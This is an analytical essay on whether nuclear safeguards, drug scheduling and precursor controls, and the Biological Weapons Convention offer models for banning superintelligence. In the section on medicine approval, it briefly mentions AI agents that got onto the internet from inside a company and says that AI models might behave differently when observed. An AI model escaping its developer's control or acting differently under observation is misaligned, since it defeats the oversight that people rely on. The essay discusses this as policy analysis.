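A plant that opens the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should have 550 kg left. If it finds 548 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for.

The meaning of this number depends on the plant. Fuel for a power reactor comes in metal assemblies that an inspector can count, so the number should be zero and anything else needs investigating. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid and leaves as a powder. Every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment, so the IAEA expects the number to differ from zero. Inspectors take their own samples to check that the operator is measuring honestly.

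Inspectors cannot be at every storeroom all year, so between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can trust their last measurement without repeating it. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If they lose it, they have to measure all the material again, and they may not be able to find it.

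When a state's figures don't add up, inspectors ask its government to explain. If it won't or can't, the agency's director general informs a board of 35 governments, which may declare the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish anyone. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the treaty allows those same five states to keep nuclear weapons.

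Groups of supplier governments also control exports. They keep lists of equipment made specially for nuclear plants, and members sell the listed items only if the buyer accepts safeguards. A second list covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The lists are meant to help governments detect a weapons programme while it is still buying equipment, before there is any plutonium to measure.

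The system is large. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that it extends in a limited form even to India, Israel and Pakistan, where inspectors check only particular items, and to the five nuclear-weapon states, which offer selected facilities for inspection. These five take part voluntarily, and inspectors do not count their warheads.

### How much material, and how soon

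Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and roughly bases its inspection goals on those estimates.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
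|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material inside spent fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The times assume that the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made every other part of the weapon. The one-month goal is too slow for such a state, which could divert plutonium the day after an inspection and finish making parts from it before the inspectors came back.

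The quantities are also disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb can take less material than a significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Its figure therefore reflects what governments will pay for as well as physics. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the agency's figures are about eight times too high.

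People who want to ban AI have nonetheless treated these figures as a model. The forum post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete things such as 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that a ban on artificial general intelligence needs equally precise limits.

This misreads the purpose of the figures. No treaty bans 8 kg of plutonium, and Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes, or about five thousand significant quantities. Inspectors use the figure to decide how closely to look, while the legal prohibition is on making a nuclear explosive, a term the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define. The post is more convincing when it says that a ban has to take effect before the catastrophe, and that measurable ingredients help. But the nuclear regime combines a rather loose prohibition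 with precise accounting, so it is a poor model for a sharp legal threshold.

### What a 1% error can hide

Precise accounting also has limits. The IAEA expects the plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant to have an error of about 1%, as a standard deviation. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the planned capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The annual balance can therefore be off by enough plutonium for ten bombs even if none has been stolen.

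An inspector who raised the alarm at every shortfall would be accusing honest operators about half the time. Suppose the inspector accepts one false alarm in twenty years. With normally distributed errors, the alarm has to be set at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. The chance of catching a real theft is then as follows:

- If someone takes 8 kg over the year, the alarm goes off with a probability of about 6%, against 5% when nobody has taken anything.
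- If someone takes 80 kg, the probability is about 26%.
- To reach 95%, the loss has to be about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* credits a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with describing the problem of safeguarding plants that handle plutonium in bulk. *Unsafeguardable* lists these plants, along with those that enrich uranium or make fresh fuel, as the hardest for the agency to safeguard.

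Taking stock more often helps. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% measurement error is under 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But frequent stocktaking interrupts the work, and a thief can still take a little each month. If the instruments always err in the same direction, adding up the monthly measurements doesn't cancel the error.

The IAEA uses cameras and radiation detectors as well as the ledger. A thief would have to carry the plutonium past them, and may not know how good they are. The agency says it cannot give absolute assurance, and that the deterrent effect of its inspections is essentially impossible to quantify. This leaves outsiders with no good way to judge how much the inspections improve safety.

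Even perfect measurement would not reveal what a government intends to do. The treaty lets its members enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a state can stockpile bomb material while inspectors watch. Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004) report in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* that US State Department officials warned their superiors in 1968 that a member could come within weeks of a nuclear arsenal by amassing fuel it called peaceful, and that the superiors filed the advice away. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for military uses that don't involve explosives, such as submarine reactors.

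Klyman and Piliero say that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work, and that AI has no equivalent. They are right that a power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, and that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this basis. But the separation is less clear than they suggest when a state insists on enriching its own uranium, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run for longer.

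### Iraq and the plants nobody declared

Bookkeeping helps even less when a country doesn't declare a plant. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong with the declared material. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors found out only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them far wider powers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, says the war's aftermath highlighted the limitations of the whole system.

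The agency had been checking whether declarations were correct, but Iraq showed that it also had to check whether they were complete. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires states to report on their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of key equipment, and to admit inspectors at short notice to places where they have declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there for microscopic particles, which may show years later that someone handled enriched uranium. About 140 states now have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, so the governments that most need watching can decline it.

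An AI treaty would face from the start the problem that nuclear inspectors met in Iraq, because a government could open its declared data centres to inspectors and train the forbidden system somewhere else. The nuclear agency learned to look for undeclared sites after a war exposed one, so the drafters of an AI treaty should know to provide for such searches.

### North Korea and the right to leave

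The measurements worked in North Korea. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. The inspectors analysed samples from its reprocessing plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When they asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its decision to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it froze its plutonium production in a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Sanctions have made the country poorer, but it still has nuclear weapons.

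The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Sovereign states rarely sign arms treaties without such a clause. This one is flawed because a member can acquire reactors and training during its years in the treaty, then leave and keep both. In the argument from existing bans, premise 4 held in this case because the inspectors detected the violation, but premise 5 failed because nobody stopped the violator.

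### Iran: measured, bombed and lost from view

Inspectors came to know Iran's nuclear programme very well, but their knowledge did not settle the dispute over it. In 2006 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council because Iran had not helped inspectors investigate its undeclared activities. When Iran defied an order to halt certain nuclear work, the council imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

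A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions and limited Iran's uranium enrichment. Under the deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it abandoned the agreement, up from two or three months before. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began to enrich uranium to 60%.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of this material. At 60% enrichment, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has likewise spoken of up to ten bombs (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)), though he added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the European Union says there is no credible civilian reason to accumulate so much (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026)).

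On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. Seventeen months afterwards, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

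The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. They also ended the inspections that could have shown where the uranium went. By November 2025 the IAEA (2025) had inspectors back at many of the sites the strikes had missed, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The agency could not carry out any inspections in Iran during the period it reviewed in September. In the following quarter it inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

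On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and since both hold vetoes, the Arms Control Association expects no action to follow.

Iran blames the countries that bombed it. Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that nobody can provide safe access to a facility under threat of attack, and that the agency withdrew its own inspectors first. He adds that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram". The inspectors did lose track of the uranium because of the bombing, but the agency says that no technical obstacle now keeps it out. The lack of a reported diversion is also weak reassurance, because the agency has been unable to look for a year and a half.

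Both sides of the AI debate could learn from Iran's case. Inspectors knew Iran's declared stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram, so verification can work well even in a hostile country. But that knowledge did not make governments agree on what to do. Two of them chose force, which reduced Iran's ability to make more material but caused them to lose track of what it already had.

### How well the treaty has worked

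In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he feared a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time. Six more have built them since, but South Africa dismantled its bombs, so nine nations have them today.

The gap between 25 and nine overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy's warning was based largely on which countries could build a bomb, and many that could did not want to. Some had an American promise of protection, and others found that the project cost too much. States with no interest in the bomb also find it easy to sign a treaty against it, so members' compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

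Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these effects in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They statistically estimated each government's existing preferences and compared treaty members with otherwise similar states outside the treaty. Members pursued nuclear weapons much less often.

This is the best evidence that the treaty itself restrained states, though it has limits. A government's preferences have to be estimated, and the estimate may miss private doubts that led it both to sign the treaty and to forgo the bomb. Only a couple of dozen states have ever seriously pursued the bomb, so the sample is small. The study also cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of American pressure on allies.

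I would still call nuclear control a success by the standard of 1963, but a ban on superintelligence may have to meet a stricter one. Nine states have the bomb, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, as many supporters of a ban believe, then the ban would fail if even one country did what North Korea did. Supporters can reply that North Korea took two decades to go from joining the treaty to its first test, and that a similar delay for AI would be worthwhile even if it was temporary.

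### Easy nukes

This form of control works only because nuclear weapons require scarce materials. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from materials as common as glass and metal. He calls these imaginary weapons "easy nukes".

Safeguards would be useless against such weapons, because no agency could track the world's glass and an ordinary kitchen would contain a significant quantity. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and they would be able to. Bostrom concludes that civilisation could survive such a discovery only if governments could watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time. He imagines each person wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag".

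The difficulty of making plutonium greatly helped the treaty and its inspectors, as the "easy nukes" example shows. A ban on something easier to make could copy every clause of the treaty and still fail. The example does assume the worst case, a weapon that needs no skill to make and leaves no time for a defence. Few real technologies are that bad, which is a fair reason to doubt that we will ever meet one, but the point about nuclear control is true even if we never do.

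Training a frontier AI model is somewhat like enriching uranium, because it takes thousands of scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But the finished model is a file. Klyman and Piliero observe that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can prevent its spread, and anyone who has it can cheaply remove its safeguards.

A material balance can detect stolen plutonium because the plant has less of it after the theft. The same method would not detect a thief who copied a laboratory's model weights, whatever the size of the file, because the laboratory would still have the original and its ledger would show no material unaccounted for.

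Someone who stole a large model would still need specialised chips to run it, so today's frontier models are not "easy nukes", weapons that anyone could make from common materials. Inspectors could count those chips as they now count fuel assemblies, and an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would have to rely mostly on counting chips before training ended. Chips would still be a less stable measure than plutonium, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, while the plutonium in a bomb does not become more potent. One stolen model can also supply everyone who has the hardware to run it, whereas each new bomb needs its own plutonium.

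## Drugs: control by lists, precursors and similarity

Drug makers can often alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result legally, whereas nuclear bomb makers have no substitute for plutonium or enriched uranium. Legislators have tried several ways to write bans that cover these altered drugs, and the results help test premise 3, that the law can define what it forbids. Governments have also tried to cut off the supply of ingredients, and economists have measured the effects.

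### Approving medicines and prohibiting drugs

"Drug regulation" refers to two systems with opposite defaults. Under medicine approval, no one may sell a new medicine until its maker has shown a regulator that it is safe and that it works. Under prohibition, a substance stays legal until the government notices that it is dangerous and bans it.

The American approval system dates from 1938. The year before, an untested liquid medicine had killed about a hundred people, many of them children, and Congress responded by requiring companies to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress also required proof of effectiveness, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Today a company submits its plans and animal data before it gives a new medicine to anyone. It then usually tests the medicine on a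 few dozen people, then hundreds, and often thousands before applying for approval.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses both systems. Its review of developers' plans and its approval step before release closely follow medicine approval. The data centre moratorium that Sanders proposed earlier would halt construction until, among other things, Congress requires the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, according to the text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Khanna's plan to license training and deployment also resembles medicine approval.

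The permanent ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar is a stricter prohibition than most drugs face. American law lets approved researchers work with even the most tightly controlled drugs, but Sanders and Casar mention no such exception in their summary. They would also have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The British bill is also a prohibition.

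Medicine approval suits a technology that changes quickly because a new medicine is unapproved whatever it contains, so the regulator needs no list of dangerous products. But trials work because a bad medicine harms only a few volunteers before it reaches the public, and because a medicine acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. An AI model might harm people outside the trial, and it might behave differently when observed. Approval before release would also have come too late for the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet from inside the company. Reviewers would have to catch that risk from the plans, before anyone had built the system.

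### Lists of named substances

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 United Nations treaty, combined earlier agreements under one set of lists. Its members restrict the listed drugs to medical and scientific use. The World Health Organization advises on which substances to add, and a commission of member states votes on them.

American law has five such lists, called schedules, which the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and people may handle these only in federally approved research. The other four schedules hold drugs with accepted medical uses, in descending order of risk. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain, is in Schedule II, and cough medicines with a little codeine are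 in Schedule V. Congress can add a drug by law, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add one by rule. In an emergency, the DEA can also put a drug in Schedule I temporarily.

A list gives fair warning, since anyone can look up whether a substance is on it, but it is always somewhat out of date. Officials know enough to list a new drug only after someone has made it, sold it and usually hurt a few people. By then the maker may have moved on to a variant. This delay mattered less when most illegal drugs came from poppies, coca and cannabis, which traffickers could not redesign every few months. Supply chains for synthetic drugs do not depend on a particular place, climate or harvest, as Eligh (2026) notes in *The new drug world*, and they have kept growing.

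The AI equivalent of a list of banned drugs would be a law that names forbidden models. It would be useless as a pre-emptive ban, because there would be no models to list yet.

### Similarity to a listed drug

Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986 to try to control new drugs before they were listed. In practice, prosecutors must show that a substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug. They must also show either that it has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claims or intends that it does. If the seller intends it for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug.

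Sellers responded with labels. Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", a term for various drugs taken for effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. He sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up", and often labelled them "not for human consumption" or stated that they contained no analogues of certain controlled drugs. A jury convicted him anyway, but the judge had not told the jurors that they could convict only if he knew he was selling something the drug laws controlled.

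The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the jury should have heard this. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in two ways. They can show that the defendant knew the drug laws controlled the substance, even if he had no idea what it was. Or they can show that he knew which substance he was selling and what made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdict. Chief Justice John Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always be enough. He pointed out that two common cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, are both also recreational drugs, and asked readers which one is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

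JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) predicted that the ruling could make convictions harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA also regards the analogue rule as a weaker tool than listing a substance by name. But the knowledge requirement is part of what makes such a vague law acceptable. When McFadden argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague, the court replied that such a requirement reduces the problem by narrowing the ban and limiting prosecutors' discretion.

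An AI law based on similarity would need a forbidden original for comparison, and no superintelligence exists to serve as one. Prosecutors would also find it hard to prove what a developer knew. A chemist who makes an analogue generally knows its structure, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until someone tests it. The law would catch a company that ran the tests, saw the result and carried on, which would give companies a reason not to test. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must prove that it was deliberate.

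### A whole chemical class

In February 2018 the DEA stopped listing fentanyl's chemical relatives one at a time and put a class of them into Schedule I. The order defines the class by chemical structure, so a laboratory can check whether a substance belongs to it without knowing the substance's effects on people. The class covers thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody has studied. The lack of research apparently prevented the DEA from making the order permanent, since permanent listing normally requires evidence about a drug's effects. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025 through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

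Some critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say the definition covers too much, because some of the chemicals may have no effect. It may also cover too little, because it misses dangerous opioids that are not related to fentanyl. Several rival bills would have provided a quick way to release any substance that proved harmless from control, but the Act that passed does not. The Act does make research easier by letting a scientist who already has a licence to study drugs in Schedule I or II begin certain new projects within 30 days of notifying the DEA.

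After 2018, makers introduced fewer new relatives of fentanyl, but from about 2019 the nitazenes, an unrelated family of opioids, began to appear in several countries. It is hard to say how much of this the American order caused, because China, the source of many fentanyl variants, also banned the whole fentanyl class in 2019.

The class rule also had little to do with most of the deaths. It does not cover ordinary fentanyl, which the law had already listed by name for decades and which was still the main cause when deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023. Selling fentanyl on the street was clearly illegal but hard to stop. An AI ban could have the same enforcement problem even with a carefully drafted definition.

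### Effect on the mind

Britain went furthest with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which covers any substance that affects a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition would include coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs that older laws already control. It bans making, importing and supplying all other psychoactive substances for human consumption, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, but allows possession for personal use outside prison.

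The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was meant to end what the government called a game of "cat and mouse", in which a slightly different drug replaced each one that was banned. It was also meant to stop shops from selling these drugs openly and to reduce both their use and the harm they did. Two and a half years later, the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) assessed the Act against all four aims.

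The Act ended shop sales of the drugs almost completely. Within six months, 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Many did so before the Act took effect. One police officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area closed before anyone could deliver a warning letter. Adult use fell considerably, mostly among people aged 16 to 24, and the researchers thought the Act was probably the main reason.

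Other results were worse. Street dealers became the main source for many users. Use by children under 16 did not change significantly, and in prisons it stayed high or rose. Deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. New substances also kept appearing. The researchers suggested that makers might still want to avoid the older drug laws, which carry heavier penalties, or that drugs designed to escape other countries' laws might be reaching Britain anyway.

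The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the same review an admission of "extensive failure" in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018). The Home Office has the stronger case on drug use, which matters most for health, although a nationwide ban leaves no unaffected region for comparison. Transform is right about the cat-and-mouse game between lawmakers and drug producers. Humphries (2022) revisited the question with later data in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* and saw a gap between politically convenient legislation and real reductions in harm.

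The Act's definition worked rather well, though. Defendants argued in court that nitrous oxide was not psychoactive, or that it counted as an exempt medicine, and the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. A new drug became illegal to sell the day it appeared, without being listed. This is encouraging for the AI bills, which also define what they ban by what it can do. But the British authorities can test a new drug in a laboratory before they prosecute. They also use the Act partly as a stopgap, moving a substance to the older, harsher list once they have evidence of serious harm, as they did with 29 drugs in June 2017. Neither step would be easy to apply to an AI system whose first serious harm might be irreversible.

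### Controlling the ingredients

A 1988 United Nations convention extended control from drugs to the chemicals used to make them, often called precursors. Most of these chemicals have large lawful uses, so the treaty does not ban them. It lists them in two tables and requires members to monitor the trade, keep track of importers and exporters, and seize shipments when there is good evidence that they are bound for an illegal laboratory. For chemicals in the more sensitive table, an importing country can ask to be notified of each shipment before it leaves. The AI bills also use the word "precursor", but often for abilities and research steps rather than physical goods.

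Precursor control appeals to governments because chemical factories are easier to find than drug laboratories. The best-known test came in 1995, when the United States acted against companies that supplied methamphetamine makers. Between May and December, the DEA seized more than 25 tonnes of chemicals from three of them. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used data from California to track the market before and after this intervention.

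| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | most of the way within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | fell by 50% | most of the way within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | fell by 35% | most of the way within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell by 50% | most of the way within 18 months |

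Property crime and violent crime hardly changed. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, attributes the recovery to the many ways suppliers can find new manufacturing processes. The evidence for a large immediate effect is strong, because many measures changed suddenly and at the same time. The evidence on how long such an effect lasts is weaker, because it comes from following one market over time while other things in that market were also changing.

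Smaller interventions did less. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted the sale of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that had restricted sales with those that had not yet done so. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but did not measurably change the price, the number of arrests or how much of the drug people took, so counting laboratories alone would have overstated the laws' success. Users seem to have switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, especially Mexico.

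Other researchers are more hopeful about precursor controls. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies led by James Cunningham, which cover 26 rules in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Rules for wholesalers often worked, while federal limits on shop sales did almost nothing. In 2007 the Mexican authorities shut down one company they accused of illegal imports, and admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico. Some effects lasted up to eight years, much longer than the recovery took after 1995.

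Giommoni admires this work but does not fully trust it, because similar rules had quite different effects and the studies tend to neglect other explanations for sudden changes in the market. Hospital admissions rose by about 20% after each of two Canadian rules. Cunningham's colleagues suggest that the rules may have driven out small producers, only for large criminal organisations to replace them.

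The successes all involved a small number of suppliers. A heroin shortage in Australia around 2001 fits this pattern. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* attributes the shortage partly to law enforcement, but stresses that conditions were unusual because a few centralised importing networks served a fairly small market on an isolated continent. Advanced AI chips come from even fewer suppliers, as Miotti points out, so the chip trade is more like these favourable cases than the ordinary drug trade. The contrast between wholesale and retail rules also suggests that an AI ban should start with the companies that make and sell chips in bulk, and leave ordinary computer owners alone.

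### The fall in fentanyl deaths

American overdose deaths had doubled roughly every eight years for four decades, a trend Midgette and Reuter (2024) described as apparently impervious to changes in policy. By then, deaths had already begun to fall. About 110,000 people died in the twelve months to June 2023, and by August 2025 the annual figure was about 72,000. Deaths involving fentanyl fell by about half. The total fell again over 2025 as a whole, though more slowly, and researchers quoted in PBS's *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025* warn that it could rise as fast as it fell.

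If a shortage of precursors caused this, it would be supply control's greatest success. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue that there was a major disruption of supply, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. They combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions of fentanyl and its availability. One of the team, Jonathan Caulkins, has doubts about ordinary enforcement. He told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers who lose a big shipment "can usually just replace it".

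Two years of falling deaths invite other explanations, and Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, examine several of them:

- Naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, went on open sale in 2023, but an early study found that only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it. Canada had made it available seven years earlier, and deaths there fell at about the same time as in the United States.
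- Congress made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed.
- Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser that causes terrible wounds. In one small study, 46 of 52 users said they had responded by taking less, changing how they took it or stopping.
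- Fentanyl may have killed so many of the people most at risk that fewer remained. Midgette and Reuter find little evidence for this, partly because nobody knows how many users there are.

Experts quoted in Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) also cite the billions of dollars from lawsuits against opioid companies and a fall in the number of teenagers who start using drugs as reasons for the decline.

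A supply shock explains some of the pattern better than the other explanations do. Deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed roughly flat, so the change was specific to fentanyl, and the fall in Canada suggests a shared cause. The evidence for a link to China is weaker. Critics doubt that Beijing took effective action before the fall began in June 2023, although the DEA reported that fentanyl became less pure during 2024 and that many Mexican producers were struggling to get certain chemicals. Reuter worked on both studies and still calls the decline largely a puzzle. People who want to ban AI can cite the decline as a sign that supply control may work on a large scale, but not yet as proof.

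### What partial success is worth

Taking less of a drug generally lowers a person's risk, and lower consumption across a country generally means fewer deaths. A drug ban can therefore do a lot of good even if it fails constantly. The 1995 intervention stopped working within eighteen months, but during that time it kept people out of hospital who would otherwise have gone.

A drug agency that consistently intercepted 90% of the fentanyl supply would be the most successful in history. The same rate could be too low for a ban on superintelligence, because the danger its supporters describe depends on whether anyone succeeds in building it at all. Suppose ten groups each try once, and the ban has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the ban stops 99% of attempts, the chance is still almost 10%.

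The number of attempts matters as much as the rate of interception. If two groups try instead of ten, a ban that stops 90% of attempts leaves a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. AI control has an advantage here because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, whereas a methamphetamine maker needs little money and has thousands of competitors. The advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper.

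Delay also has a different value for AI. Delaying superintelligence by eighteen months would keep people safe from it for that time, but the whole danger would still lie ahead. The chance of catastrophe with the ban, *q* in the inequality that weighs the ban's costs against its benefits, would barely fall unless researchers used the time to make the eventual system safer, or governments used it to build something more durable. A supporter who expects some developers to evade the ban should therefore explain how the extra months would be used.

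A ban can also change who remains in a trade. British shopkeepers stopped selling the new drugs almost at once and left the trade to street dealers. The large AI companies have offices, investors and famous executives, which makes them much more like the shopkeepers, and most would probably obey a ban that their government meant to enforce. Any group that kept developing banned AI would have to be good at hiding and would be unlikely to show its safety tests to anyone.

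## Biological weapons: control by purpose, without inspectors

A vaccine maker and a weapons programme may grow the same anthrax bacteria in the same kind of tank. Banning the microbes would therefore stop medical research, and banning the equipment could close breweries. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that governments once considered restricting breweries because their equipment could also be used to make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoids both problems by banning a purpose instead of particular microbes or equipment.

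### What Article I forbids

Members of the convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. Lawyers call the rule on microbes and toxins the general-purpose criterion, because it covers every agent and depends only on what someone holds it for. A hospital may keep plague bacteria to check its diagnostic tests, and an army may keep them to develop a vaccine, but an army that keeps them to fill bombs breaks the treaty.

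Defining the ban by purpose lets it cover new inventions, which many drug laws failed to do. The drafters finished in 1971, before genetic engineering existed, yet the convention covers engineered microbes without amendment. It would also cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon. The convention also has no numerical threshold for negotiators to manipulate. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

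Inspectors cannot see a purpose, which makes a ban based on purpose hard to verify. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists conclude true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but records of bacterial stocks prove very little because bacteria multiply. The words "in quantities" help somewhat, since a laboratory that studies a disease has no use for a tonne of the germ that causes it.

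Defensive research makes it harder to tell permitted work from prohibited work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. American officials called the work defensive, but critics replied that Article I makes no exception for defensive copies of a delivery weapon. The United States might well have called the same work a violation if another country had done it.

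### Why the convention has no inspectors

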